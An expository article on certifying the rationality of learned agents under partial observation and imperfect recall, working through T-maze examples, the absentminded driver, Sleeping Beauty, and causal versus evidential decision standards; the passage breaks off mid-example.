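# Certifying that learned agents act rationally under partial observation and imperfect recall

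## What does it mean to certify that an agent acts rationally?

In decision theory and economics, an agent acts rationally when it chooses the available course of action with the highest expected utility given its information. The agent can be a person, a firm or a computer program. A learned agent is a neural network whose behaviour comes from training. Nobody wrote the rules it follows, so reading its code doesn't show whether it acts rationally. Certifying such an agent means producing a certificate, which is evidence that others can check and that proves a stated claim about the agent's behaviour, for instance that no other way of acting would raise its expected utility by more than 0.05.

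Judging whether an agent acts rationally "given its information" is difficult because one must first determine what that information is. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) gives the example of someone hunting for a mislaid phone who checks several seemingly irrelevant places. The search looks foolish to an onlooker who can see the phone, but it may be the best one possible for someone with a faulty memory of where the phone was last. Judging it requires knowing what the searcher saw and how much of it they still remember.

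### An agent in a corridor

The T-maze is a standard small test of memory for agents trained by reward. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) traces it to Bakker (2001). A sign at the entrance points left or right, each with probability 1/2. The agent then walks down a corridor of identical cells to a junction with two doors and opens one. In the version in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (2024), the correct turn earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0.

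The agent's history is everything it has observed and done up to a given moment, such as seeing the sign and then taking some number of steps forward. Its policy (or strategy) is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation the agent can tell apart. "Open the door the sign indicated" and "open the left door" are both policies.

The usual mathematical model for such a task is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A hidden state changes with the agent's actions, and the agent receives only signals about it. In the corridor the hidden state consists of the agent's position and the door with the reward behind it. From the signals the agent can work out a belief state, the probability distribution over hidden states that follows from its full history by Bayes' rule. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the old belief $b$ becomes

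$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s') \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s),$$

where $T$ gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ and $O$ the probability of observing $o$ there. Suppose the sign is right only 80% of the time and points left. The belief that the reward is on the left goes from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. The blank cells of the corridor carry no news, so the belief is still 0.8 at the junction. The agent should open the left door, it will be wrong one time in five, and no policy without further information does better. The belief state summarises the whole history, as Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, explain, so an agent that tracks it can throw the rest away at no cost.

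### Never told, or told and forgotten

A real agent may retain much less than a belief state. Its memory state is whatever it retains of its history when it acts. Morrill, Greenwald and Bowling (2021), in *The Partially Observable History Process*, describe how this state forms. The agent starts in some internal state, and an update function changes that state after each action and each observation. All the courses of events that end in the same internal state form an information set, a set of decision points that the agent cannot tell apart. Game theorists usually specify the information sets when they set up a problem. A neural network's information sets depend on its update function, so a tester who does not know that function does not know which decision points each set contains.

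An agent has perfect recall if it always remembers which information sets it passed through and what it did there. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) formalizes this by defining the agent's experience at a decision point as the sequence of information sets and own actions that led to it. Perfect recall requires that any two points in the same information set have the same experience. Otherwise the agent has imperfect recall, meaning it loses some information it once had.

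*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites a result of Ritzberger (1999) that perfect recall amounts to three independent properties: the agent never forgets what it knew, never forgets what it did, and can always tell past, present and future apart. Any of these properties can fail in the corridor.

- The agent reads the sign and has lost it by the time it reaches the doors. If the sign was reliable, its expected reward falls from 1 to 1/2.
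- In place of the sign there is a lever, with which the agent itself sets the rewarded door, and at the junction it cannot recall which way it pulled. This loss costs nothing if the agent settles its policy beforehand (pull left, open left).
- The cells look alike and the agent keeps no count of its steps. One run then takes it through the same information set many times without its knowing. This is absentmindedness. It does no harm while "walk on" is the right move in every cell, and a good deal of harm to a driver who must leave a motorway at the second of two identical exits.

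Imperfect recall in the formal sense doesn't necessarily make an agent perform worse. An agent that stores one bit to remember the sign, and can see whether it is in the corridor or at the junction, opens the right door every time even though it forgets how far it has walked.

*What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes partial observation, where the agent never observed the missing information, from imperfect recall, where the agent observed it and later forgot it. Under partial observation, several hidden states are consistent with the same history, whereas imperfect recall leaves the agent in the same memory state after several different histories.

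Partial observation and imperfect recall can look the same at the junction. Suppose one agent walked past the sign with the lights off and another read the sign but forgot it. Neither has a reason to prefer one of the two doors, so each can expect a payoff of 1/2. Berker and colleagues measure the loss from missing information as the ratio of the best expected payoff with the information to the best without it. For both agents this ratio is 1 / (1/2) = 2, and no choice of nonnegative payoffs would make it higher.

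But the forgetful agent can act on the sign before forgetting it. Suppose a side room at the entrance pays 0.9 if the sign points left and nothing if it points right. The forgetful agent can enter the side room when the sign points left, walk on when it points right, and always open the right-hand door at the junction. This policy earns 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95, because the agent reaches the junction only when the sign pointed right. The agent in the dark has no such policy. It earns 0.45 by entering the side room and 0.5 by guessing at the doors. A tester who watched only the junction would see the forgetful agent open the same door on every visit and could not tell that its overall policy is excellent.

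The two defects also differ in the general theory. Berker and colleagues prove that, in the worst case over all nonnegative payoffs, the value of perfect information (to an agent with perfect recall) is always a whole number, while the value of recall can be a fraction and is harder to compute, assuming some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory. Their proofs don't cover absentmindedness, which Piccione and Rubinstein show is the only case in which an agent can do strictly better by randomising than by following any fixed plan.

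### Why an artificial agent forgets

Computer memory is cheap and reliable, and most formal models in AI, including the POMDP, assume perfect recall. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, therefore ask why anyone should study agents that forget. There are several reasons, some technical and some deliberate.

The most obvious cause of imperfect recall is a finite state. A recurrent network carries forward a fixed number of values, however long its history. In linear attention, a recent family of recurrent networks, these values form a matrix, and some versions multiply the old matrix by a factor below 1 before adding each new item. At a constant factor of 0.9, the trace of a sign read at the entrance shrinks to about 1.5% of its original strength after forty cells. The factor depends on the input, so training can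 in principle teach the network to keep it near 1. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured how much these states can hold. The number of associations a network could retrieve grew roughly in proportion to the size of its state, at about one association per 32 numbers with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. One layer trained directly on the task retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs. Yet ordinary language-model training did not reliably teach a linear-attention model even to copy text from its own context. A network can therefore forget information that its state has room to hold, so the size of the state gives a tester only an upper limit on the network's memory.

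Carrying a cue down the corridor of a T-maze takes very little memory. In the experiments of *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026), the networks that kept the cue to the end and turned correctly carried between 1.0 and 1.5 bits down the corridor when the cue contained one bit, and exactly 2 bits when it contained two.

Language model agents have a second limit, the context window, the stretch of text a model can take in at once. The model loses whatever falls outside it, unless the surrounding software keeps a summary. Some models restrict attention further, and *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) lists several designs that limit it to a fixed-size local window plus a handful of other tokens. If the window covers twenty steps and the corridor has forty, the sign has usually dropped out of the window before the agent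 sees a door.

Other agents forget because somebody wants them to. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law and imagine a medical system that looks for blood donors. People will hesitate to tell it their HIV status unless it deletes what it learns about everyone it turns down. Schlegel and Sun consider agents that forget for commercial reasons. A seller of information can let a buyer's agent inspect it before the sale, provided that secure hardware guarantees the agent will forget it if the sale falls through.

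Finally, one agent may consist of many copies. A company can run the same model for thousands of users at once, and a copy in one conversation has no access to what another copy saw. If one copy reads the sign and another stands at the doors, the pair behaves like a single agent that read the sign and forgot it. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Isbell (1957) with treating the forgetful decision maker as an organisation of many agents who share the same interests. Developers can also create this structure deliberately in safety testing. When they test a model in simulation, they need it to be unable to detect whether it is in a simulation or has been in one before.

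### Rational and rationalisable

A certificate can support either of two claims, and they differ a great deal in strength.

The stronger claim is that the policy is rational, meaning that it is optimal or nearly optimal for a stated goal. Regret is the expected utility a policy loses compared with the best available policy, and a policy is ε-optimal if its regret is at most ε. Regret therefore depends on which policies are available. An agent that always opens the left door has regret 1/2 if it could have used the sign. If its memory state no longer records the sign, its regret is 0, because every policy available to it has expected utility 1/2.

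A tester can refute this claim by showing one available policy that earns more, but proving it requires an upper bound on what every available policy could earn. This bound is easy to find in the example with the sign that is right 80% of the time. At the junction, the probability that either door is correct is never above 0.8 given what the agent can know, so an agent that earns 0.8 is optimal. In large problems, finding the bound is the hard part of the proof.

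The weaker claim is that the behaviour is rationalisable, meaning it is consistent with optimal choice under at least one combination of goal, prior and information process that the tester allows. The strength of this claim depends on how much the tester allows. The table covers three agents, each observed over many runs in the corridor with a reliable sign.

| Behaviour | Rational if the agent remembers the sign? | Rational if it has lost the sign? | Rationalisable with the goal fixed and any information allowed? | Rationalisable with any goal allowed? |
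|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always opens the indicated door | Yes | Cannot happen | Yes | Yes |
| Always opens the left door | No, regret 1/2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Always opens the other door | No, regret 1 | Cannot happen | No | Yes |

When the goal is fixed, the third agent fails because no information could make its choices rational. It always opens the door without the reward, so it would gain by switching doors whatever it had seen. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) studies this kind of test for sequences of choices, where the utility function is known and the agent's information is not, and finds that many patterns of choice pass but some fail. If the goal is also left open, even the third agent passes, because it may dislike rewards. Any behavior is optimal for an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, so every agent passes a test that allows that goal.

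Game theorists use "rationalisable" in another sense. Bernheim and Pearce independently introduced it in 1984 for strategies that players might choose if all of them are rational and this is common knowledge among them. Dekel and Gul state in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* that such players choose strategies that survive iterated deletion of dominated ones. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, one of Bob's three strategies is dominated because it gives him a lower payoff than another whatever Ann does, so Ann can rule it out. One of her own strategies is then dominated too. In both senses, a choice is rationalisable if some belief would make it the best one. But the game-theoretic sense concerns what players with known payoffs think about each other, so it doesn't fit a lone agent in a corridor.

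### How a test goes wrong

A test can pass an irrational agent or fail a rational one by chance alone. Suppose a tester runs the corridor ten times and requires the correct door every time. An agent that reads a reliable sign but guesses anyway passes with probability 1/1,024. An agent that perfectly follows the sign that is right 80% of the time fails with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. More runs will not correct the second error. The standard is wrong for that agent because meeting it requires knowledge the agent never had.

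Wrong assumptions about memory cause the same problem. Zhu and colleagues trained simulated agents in a T-maze where the agent must first visit a room to see an object and then find the matching arm, and where the reward shrinks with time. At every step, each stored sighting of the object had a fixed chance of vanishing. With no forgetting, the agent took one look and went straight to the correct arm. At a 40% chance it lingered to collect more sightings, at 70% it went back to check again, and at 100% it skipped the room and guessed. An observer who assumed perfect memory would judge the last three agents wasteful, careless or random, though each had adapted to the memory it had, if not necessarily optimally. The training method, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, does not guarantee an optimal result, so a certificate would have to establish optimality separately.

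The error a tester risks making depends on what they know, which varies widely between testers. Testers who know less also tend to make the weaker claim instead of the stronger one, because a tester who does not know the agent's goal can check only whether its behavior fits some goal.

- The reward. In a maze the designer fixes it. For people and large language models, Berker and colleagues note, payoffs may be difficult to specify or may shift from one context to the next.
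- The environment, meaning how states change and how reliable the signals are. A tester who thinks the 80% sign is infallible will put one run in five down to the agent.
- The observations the agent received on each run. Without a record of where the sign pointed, bad luck and bad judgement look alike.
- The memory. Zhu and colleagues could recover an agent's rate of forgetting from fewer than a hundred steps, but they gave their method the environment and the form of the forgetting in advance. Even so, in the run they illustrate, the estimate wavered for a time between 0.4 and 0.6, because agents with different memories can act alike.
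- The network's internals. With access to them a tester can look for a trace of the sign in the agent's state at the junction. Finding one does not show that the agent's choice depends on it.

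## What is it rational to do when one forgets?

An agent with perfect recall does equally well whether it settles its whole policy in advance or decides afresh at every step using its current beliefs. Piccione and Rubinstein showed that the two methods can lead to different choices when the agent forgets. A tester must then choose which method sets the standard of rationality. Economists and philosophers have argued about this since 1997, mostly over one example.

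### The absentminded driver

A man sits in a bar planning his drive home. He gets home by taking the second motorway exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads into a dangerous area, worth 0. If he drives past both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another. Both exits therefore lie in one information set, and his policy is a single number $p$, the probability that he drives on when he reaches an exit.

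No fixed plan gets him home. If he always leaves he gets 0, and if he always drives on he gets 1. Tossing a coin at each exit already does better, at 1.25. In general he gets home with probability $p(1-p)$ and reaches the motel with probability $p^2$, so his expected utility is

$$U(p) = 4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

This peaks at $p = 2/3$, where it equals 4/3, so the best plan he can make at the bar is to drive on two times in three.

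Now suppose he is following this policy and an exit comes up. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so over many such nights three in every five exits he meets are first exits. It seems natural for him to believe with probability 3/5 that this is the first one. Suppose he reconsiders, and thinks he can pick a new probability $q$ of driving on, for this exit and for any exit still to come. If he is at the first exit, $q$ is worth $4q - 3q^2$. If he is at the second, it is worth $q + 4(1-q) = 4 - 3q$. Overall he expects

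$$V(q) = \tfrac{3}{5}(4q - 3q^2) + \tfrac{2}{5}(4 - 3q),$$

which peaks at $q = 1/3$. Switching promises 1.8 and staying with 2/3 promises 1.6, so he wants to change his plan. Yet he has learned nothing surprising, since he knew all along that he would reach an exit, and he wants the same things as before. Giving in would also cost him. He has the same thought at the first exit as at the second, so he would really drive on with probability 1/3 throughout, and that policy is worth only 1.

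A driver who expects to re-plan does not settle at 1/3 either. If he assumes he drives on with probability 1/3, his belief that he is at the first exit rises to 3/4 and the best $q$ becomes 1/2, which changes the belief again. Re-planning leaves the policy unchanged only at $p = 4/9$. Piccione and Rubinstein call such a policy time consistent. Its expected payoff is 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than that of the best policy, so the best policy is not time consistent.

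The clash can also arise without absentmindedness. The forgetful agent in the corridor does best by planning to take the side room if it reads "left" and to open the right-hand door otherwise. When it reads "left", though, walking on and opening the left-hand door would yield 1, compared with 0.9 for the side room. This gives it a reason to switch, but by the time it reaches the doors it will have forgotten why, and it will open the right-hand one.

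Battigalli (1997) proposed a rule for such cases. An agent that reconsiders may change its present action and its behaviour in situations the original plan would never have reached, but it can't give new instructions to a later self that the old plan already covers. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to comments on the example, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) answered that an agent can sometimes pass on an instruction without the information behind it. An officer in the field may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to tell it to fire. Similarly, an agent might forget the sign but remember "open the left door". An agent that can do this has more memory than its information sets allow for, so a tester should redraw them before judging the agent.

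### Controlling one action at a time

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) denied that there is a paradox. They argued that the driver can decide only what to do at the exit where he is, though he knows he would reason the same way at the other. Unlike in the re-planning calculation, he therefore chooses only whether to leave or drive on now, with his behaviour at the other exit held at the planned 2/3.

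The driver believes he is at the first exit with probability 3/5. Leaving gives him 0 there and 4 at the second exit, so he expects $\tfrac{3}{5}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{2}{5}\cdot 4 = \tfrac{8}{5}$. If he drives on at the first exit, he reaches the second, where he leaves with probability 1/3 and drives on with probability 2/3, for an average of 2. If he drives on at the second, he gets 1. Driving on is therefore also worth $\tfrac{3}{5}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{2}{5}\cdot 1 = \tfrac{8}{5}$. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. No other policy makes him indifferent. If his probability $p$ of driving on were below 2/3, he would rather drive on, and if it were above 2/3, he would rather leave.

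Piccione and Rubinstein had described the same idea in their original article, calling it the "modified multiself approach". They split the driver into a separate self for each visit to an exit, and each self takes the behaviour of all the others as given, even one in an identical situation. They also proved that every ex ante optimal policy passes this test in any finite decision problem. Gilboa went further in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997), arguing that one should never write down a problem in which the same information set occurs twice in one run. For the driver this means two agents, with chance deciding which of them meets the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein objected that this is a different problem. If one agent always leaves and the other always drives on, neither wants to change, and together they average 2, which a single driver cannot achieve.

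Their response to Aumann and colleagues was milder. They found the assumptions plausible, but saw no compelling reason to treat them as the only way to read the problem. If controlling a future action takes wizardry, they asked, what "mysterious psychic process" convinces a driver that a change of mind now is a one-off, when the same circumstances may come up again in a few minutes? They also offered a new version of the puzzle. A driver runs a program that computes the rational policy, and at each exit he can either carry out its answer or permanently replace the program with one that drives on with some other fixed probability. If the program's answer is rational, he should presumably never want to replace it. But he does want to replace the 2/3 program, by the calculation that led to 1/3, and the 4/9 program is the only one he never wants to replace. They added that it is easy to devise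 a test that 4/9 fails, and said they were "still confused" about how to resolve the paradox.

If the driver were sure he was at the first exit, $V$ would be the same function as $U$ and the conflict would disappear. Halpern proposed something similar in 1997, in which the driver reconsiders his plan only the first time he reaches an exit. Piccione and Rubinstein saw no reason why a driver who reviews and confirms his plan should rule out being at the second exit.

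Most later writers have sided with Aumann and colleagues on the main point. Rabinowicz, in *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003), accepts that the driver's evaluation of his strategy changes on the road but calls the danger of dynamic inconsistency only apparent. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extend the multiself approach to games with several players. When forgetful players randomise at each decision, such a game may have no Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone), but multiself equilibria always exist. They concede that their concepts fit less well where a player can control her own future actions. Halpern and Pass, in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, take an ex ante view, in which players choose their strategies before the game starts and are committed to them.

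Some still disagree. Piccione and Rubinstein list Binmore and Lipman among those who gave arguments for a policy other than the ex ante optimal one. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* constructs a case in which the optimal policy fails even the one-action test. The case requires a stranger kind of memory, in which the decision points no longer divide cleanly into information sets. For example, a driver might recognise the first exit when he is at it but be unable to tell, at the second, which exit he has reached.

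For a tester, part of this dispute depends on whether the agent can change its policy on the road. If training has fixed the policy and the agent can't rewrite it, the re-planning that leads to 4/9 isn't an option. If the agent can write itself a new instruction that it will obey later, it can re-plan, and the inconsistency is real.

### Sleeping Beauty

The calculations at the exit all relied on the belief of 3/5, but that number is controversial. Philosophers know the issue from the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga introduced in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On Heads they wake her on Monday only. On Tails they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed Heads?

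*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer, 2015) sets out the standard arguments. "Halfers" answer 1/2 because that was Sleeping Beauty's degree of belief in Heads on Sunday, and she has learned nothing since, because she knew she would wake at least once. "Thirders" answer 1/3 because, if the experimenters repeat the procedure many times, only a third of all awakenings follow Heads.

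Both answers extend to any problem with information sets. Write $\mu$ for the policy, $h$ for a decision point, and $P(h \mid \mu)$ for the probability that the policy leads there. *Generalised thirding* assigns to each point $h$ in the information set $I$ the probability

$$P_{GT}(h \mid \mu, I) = \frac{P(h \mid \mu)}{\sum_{h' \in I} P(h' \mid \mu)}.$$

The denominator is the expected number of visits to $I$, which can be greater than 1. For Beauty, each of the three possible awakenings has probability 1/2, so the denominator is 3/2 and the Heads awakening gets probability 1/3. For the driver, the formula gives the first exit probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5.

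*Generalised double halving* assigns probabilities to complete courses of events instead. If $z$ is a course of events that passes through $I$ at least once, then

$$P_{GDH}(z \mid \mu, I) = \frac{P(z \mid \mu)}{P(I \mid \mu)},$$

where $P(I \mid \mu)$ is the probability of reaching $I$ at all. Every other course of events gets 0. Beauty is certain to wake, so Heads keeps its 1/2. If someone then tells her that it is Monday she stays at 1/2, since a Monday awakening was certain too, and this is the "double" in the name. The driver who halves thinks on the road exactly what he thought in the bar: he will end up in the dangerous area with probability 1/3, at home with 2/9 and in the motel with 4/9. The formula says nothing about which exit he is at. If he splits the probability of each course evenly over the exits on it, he gets 2/3 for the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein introduced both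 rules, as "consistency" and "Z-consistency", and did not take a firm view on which was right. Without absentmindedness the two agree.

Thirding oddly lets beliefs change without new information. The driver values his trip at 4/3 in the bar and at 8/5 as soon as he sees an exit, so he would then turn down a buyout that he thought fair in the bar. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) explains the effect with a forgetful passenger in a car that leaves the motorway with probability 1/2 at each of two identical exits. The passenger's probability of reaching the end of the road is 1/4 at the start and 1/3 at an exit. A $30 ticket that pays $100 at the end of the road therefore has an expected loss of $5 at the start and an expected gain of $3.33 at an exit.

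This is less irrational than it looks. Under the rule "buy a ticket at every exit", the passenger holds one losing ticket with probability 1/2, two losing tickets with probability 1/4, and two winning tickets with probability 1/4, for an average gain of $5. The thirder's higher probability accounts for the passenger holding more tickets on the runs where the car gets further.

### Three standards

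To turn a belief into a choice, the agent also needs a view of what its choice affects. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent counts only what its present act causes and treats its behaviour at every other visit as fixed. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent also treats the act as evidence about what it does elsewhere, and so assumes that it acts the same way on every visit to the same information set. Tewolde and colleagues combine each theory with one of the belief rules, which leaves a tester with three standards. Let $U(\mu)$ be the expected utility of a policy $\mu$ before the problem begins.

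**Ex ante optimality.** The policy $\mu$ is ex ante optimal if $U(\mu) \geq U(\mu')$ for every available policy $\mu'$.

**CDT equilibrium, with generalised thirding.** Let $U(\mu \mid h, a)$ be the expected utility of taking action $a$ at point $h$ and following $\mu$ from then on. The policy is a CDT equilibrium if, at every information set $I$ it reaches with positive probability, each action $a$ that it sometimes takes there satisfies

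$$\sum_{h \in I} P_{GT}(h \mid \mu, I)\, U(\mu \mid h, a) \;\geq\; \sum_{h \in I} P_{GT}(h \mid \mu, I)\, U(\mu \mid h, a')$$

for every alternative action $a'$.

**EDT equilibrium, with generalised double halving.** Let $\mu_{I \to \alpha}$ be the policy that chooses with probabilities $\alpha$ on every visit to $I$ and otherwise follows $\mu$. The policy is an EDT equilibrium if, at every information set $I$ it reaches with positive probability,

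$$\sum_{z} P_{GDH}(z \mid \mu, I)\, u(z) \;\geq\; \sum_{z} P_{GDH}(z \mid \mu_{I \to \alpha}, I)\, u(z)$$

for every $\alpha$, where $u(z)$ is the utility of the course of events $z$.

The EDT condition must hold for every $\alpha$, including randomized choices, because checking only deterministic ones can miss an improvement. For example, a driver who always drives on gets a payoff of 1. His only other deterministic choice under EDT is to leave at every exit, which gives 0. But driving on with probability 2/3 gives an expected payoff of 4/3, so he is not in an EDT equilibrium. The CDT test needs only deterministic alternatives. The same driver fails it because he thinks each exit is equally likely and expects 2 from leaving.

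The standards form a ladder. Every ex ante optimal policy is an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium. When there is no absentmindedness the two equilibrium standards coincide. A tester who finds a profitable one-off change has therefore refuted all three claims at once, while a policy that passes the CDT test may still fail the others. (The higher rungs can also be harder to check.)

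The halving formula explains the upper part of the ladder. The agent's behaviour at $I$ cannot alter the probability of reaching $I$, so multiplying the EDT expected utility by $P(I \mid \mu)$ gives exactly the part of $U(\mu)$ that a change at $I$ can affect. A policy is therefore an EDT equilibrium exactly when no change at a single information set can raise its ex ante utility.

The driver example also illustrates the CDT test. If he drives on with probability $p$, he expects driving on now to beat leaving now by $(4 - 6p)/(1 + p)$. Multiplying this by $1 + p$, the expected number of exits he meets, gives $4 - 6p$, the slope of $U(p)$. Tewolde and colleagues prove that, in general, the thirder's expected utility for an action, times the expected number of visits, is the rate at which ex ante utility changes as the action becomes more likely. A CDT equilibrium is thus a policy from which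 no small shift at one information set brings a gain proportional to the size of the shift. Such a policy may be a local maximum of ex ante utility, but it may also be a local minimum, since the slope is zero there too.

A game that Conitzer calls Three Awakenings contains such a valley. Experimenters wake Beauty three times, with no coin toss, and each time she presses Left or Right without remembering the other days. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. Nobody disputes her beliefs, since each day has probability 1/3. Conitzer assumes that she must press the same button on both other days. Whichever button that is, pressing Right today earns her $100 more than pressing Left. She therefore presses Right every day and collects $100, although pressing Left every day would have paid $200.

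If she can also randomise, the game has three CDT equilibria. The first is to press Right with a probability of about 0.15, which is the ex ante optimum and earns about $221. The second is to press Right every time, which earns $100. The third is to press Right with a probability of about 0.85, which earns about $79, less than any other available policy.

### Why each belief rule needs its own decision theory

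Thirding goes with CDT because the calculation must take the number of visits into account exactly once. A causal reasoner evaluates one action at a time, so its beliefs must give more weight to courses of events in which it acts more often. An evidential reasoner already adds up the effects of acting the same way on every visit, so it would count the visits twice if its beliefs also favoured courses with more visits.

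Conitzer's counterexamples show the two mistakes. Each time Beauty wakes, she presses one of two buttons, Left or Right. Left pays only in a Heads awakening, and Right pays 2 in each Tails awakening. In one version Left pays 3, so always pressing Right is best, with an average total of 2, compared with 1.5 for always pressing Left. In the other, which Conitzer credits to an anonymous reviewer, Left pays 5, so always pressing Left is best, with an average total of 2.5 compared with 2. The table gives the payoff each kind of reasoner expects from each button on waking.

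| Reasoner | Left pays 3 (Right is best) | Left pays 5 (Left is best) |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with thirding | Left 1, Right 4/3: chooses Right | Left 5/3, Right 4/3: chooses Left |
| EDT with halving | Left 3/2, Right 2: chooses Right | Left 5/2, Right 2: chooses Left |
| CDT with halving | Left 3/2, Right 1: chooses Left, wrongly | Left 5/2, Right 1: chooses Left |
| EDT with thirding | Left 1, Right 8/3: chooses Right | Left 5/3, Right 8/3: chooses Right, wrongly |

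A bookmaker can turn these mistakes into certain losses with a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. Conitzer reports that Hitchcock (2004) built a Dutch book against halfers who reason causally, and that Briggs (2010) built one against thirders who reason evidentially.

On Sunday, the bookmaker offers the causal halfer a bet that wins 16 on Tails and loses 15 on Heads. At every awakening he offers her another that wins 11 on Heads and loses 10 on Tails. Beauty thinks Heads and Tails equally likely, so she expects to gain 0.5 from each bet when it is offered, and she accepts them all. She loses 15 and wins 11 on Heads, and wins 16 but loses 10 twice on Tails, so she loses 4 either way. A causal thirder declines the bet at the awakenings because she thinks Tails twice as likely as Heads, and an evidential halfer declines it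 because she realises she would be taking it twice on Tails.

The Sunday bet against the evidential thirder wins her 14 on Heads and loses her 12 on Tails, and the bet at each awakening wins her 5 on Tails and loses her 16 on Heads. On waking, she gives Tails a probability of 2/3 and assumes that she will win the 5 twice if the coin landed Tails, so she expects $\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 10 - \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 16 = \tfrac{4}{3}$ and accepts. Her total loss is 2 whether the coin landed Heads or Tails.

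The same mismatches also lower the average payoff in the driver's problem, but by less. A driver who combines EDT with thirding picks the $p$ that maximises $(8p - 6p^2)/(1 + p)$, which is about 0.53, and averages 1.28. One who combines CDT with halving (splitting each course evenly over its exits) settles at a $p$ of about 0.74 and averages 1.32. Both matched pairs, EDT with halving and CDT with thirding, lead to $p = 2/3$ and the maximum average of 4/3.

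Conitzer has a general result for what he calls additive games, where Beauty's actions affect neither her later awakenings nor what she will know in them, and where the payoffs of separate actions add up. In such games a causal thirder always maximises her ex ante expected payoff. So no bookmaker can lead her into a sure loss with bets of this kind, because she could have refused them all and lost nothing. Outside additive games, the ladder gives only the weaker guarantee that the best policy is among the equilibria, and Three Awakenings shows how bad the other equilibria can be.

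Conitzer does not think his result settles what Beauty should believe. A determined halfer can reply that once Beauty is awake, she should maximise expected payoff by her present beliefs, regardless of what looked best on Sunday. That reply is fair in a debate about belief, but it matters less to someone certifying an agent, who cares how well the policy performs and can treat the belief rule as a tool for working that out.

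The evidential pair also has a weakness. Suppose a three-sided coin can land Heads, Tails or Edge. On Heads Beauty wakes once in a red room, on Tails once in a blue room, and on Edge once in each. The colours stand in for Conitzer's two information sets. Left pays 3 on Heads or Tails, and Right pays 2 per awakening on Edge. Always choosing Left is best, averaging 2, while always choosing Right averages 4/3. In the red room an evidential halfer thinks Heads and Edge equally likely. She also reasons that she would make the same choice in the blue room, since it is just like the red one. Right then looks worth $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 4 = 2$ and Left only 1.5, so she chooses Right. The formal definition of an EDT equilibrium avoids this by holding behaviour at all other information sets fixed. This makes it a better guide to good policies in this game, but it no longer quite describes what a thoroughgoing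 evidential reasoner would do.

The causal pair also applies to problems without memory loss. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take an open box containing $1,000 as well. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. A causal reasoner normally takes both, since the contents are already settled. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines how such a reasoner might avoid this choice if it suspects that it may be a simulation the predictor is running to find out what the agent will do.

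A predictor can be right 75% of the time by tossing a coin, filling the box at random on Heads and simulating the agent on Tails. The agent then faces the boxes once on Heads and twice on Tails, as in Sleeping Beauty. A thirder gives probability 1/3 to being the simulation, so taking one box looks better by $\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1{,}000{,}000 - \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 1{,}000$, or about $332,667. Multiplied by the 3/2 expected visits, that is $499,000, exactly the ex ante advantage. Cooper and colleagues generalise thirding so that the ex ante optimal policy always passes the causal test, provided that everything that depends on the agent behaves in a way that varies smoothly with the agent's policy. If that behaviour jumps suddenly, the method can fail, and in some of those problems no reasonable rule for assigning such beliefs would make it work.

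### One payoff table, two kinds of forgetting

A small example is enough to distinguish the three standards. An agent chooses between A and B twice, and its payoff depends on both choices.

| | Second choice A | Second choice B |
|---|---|---|
| **First choice A** | 2 | 0 |
| **First choice B** | 0 | 1 |

The best policy is to choose A both times. Consider an agent that always chooses B and earns 1.

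Suppose first that the agent knows which choice it is facing but, at the second, has forgotten what it did at the first. The two choices then lie in different information sets, and each comes up once. If the agent always plays B, changing either choice alone leaves it with one A and one B, which earns 0. Randomising at only one of the choices earns between 0 and 1. Always-B is therefore both a CDT equilibrium and an EDT equilibrium, though it earns half of the best possible payoff. Moving to always-A requires changing both choices at once, and both equilibrium tests consider only one information set at a time. Piccione and Rubinstein give an example of the same form, in which an inferior plan survives because each self treats the other's mistake as a given.

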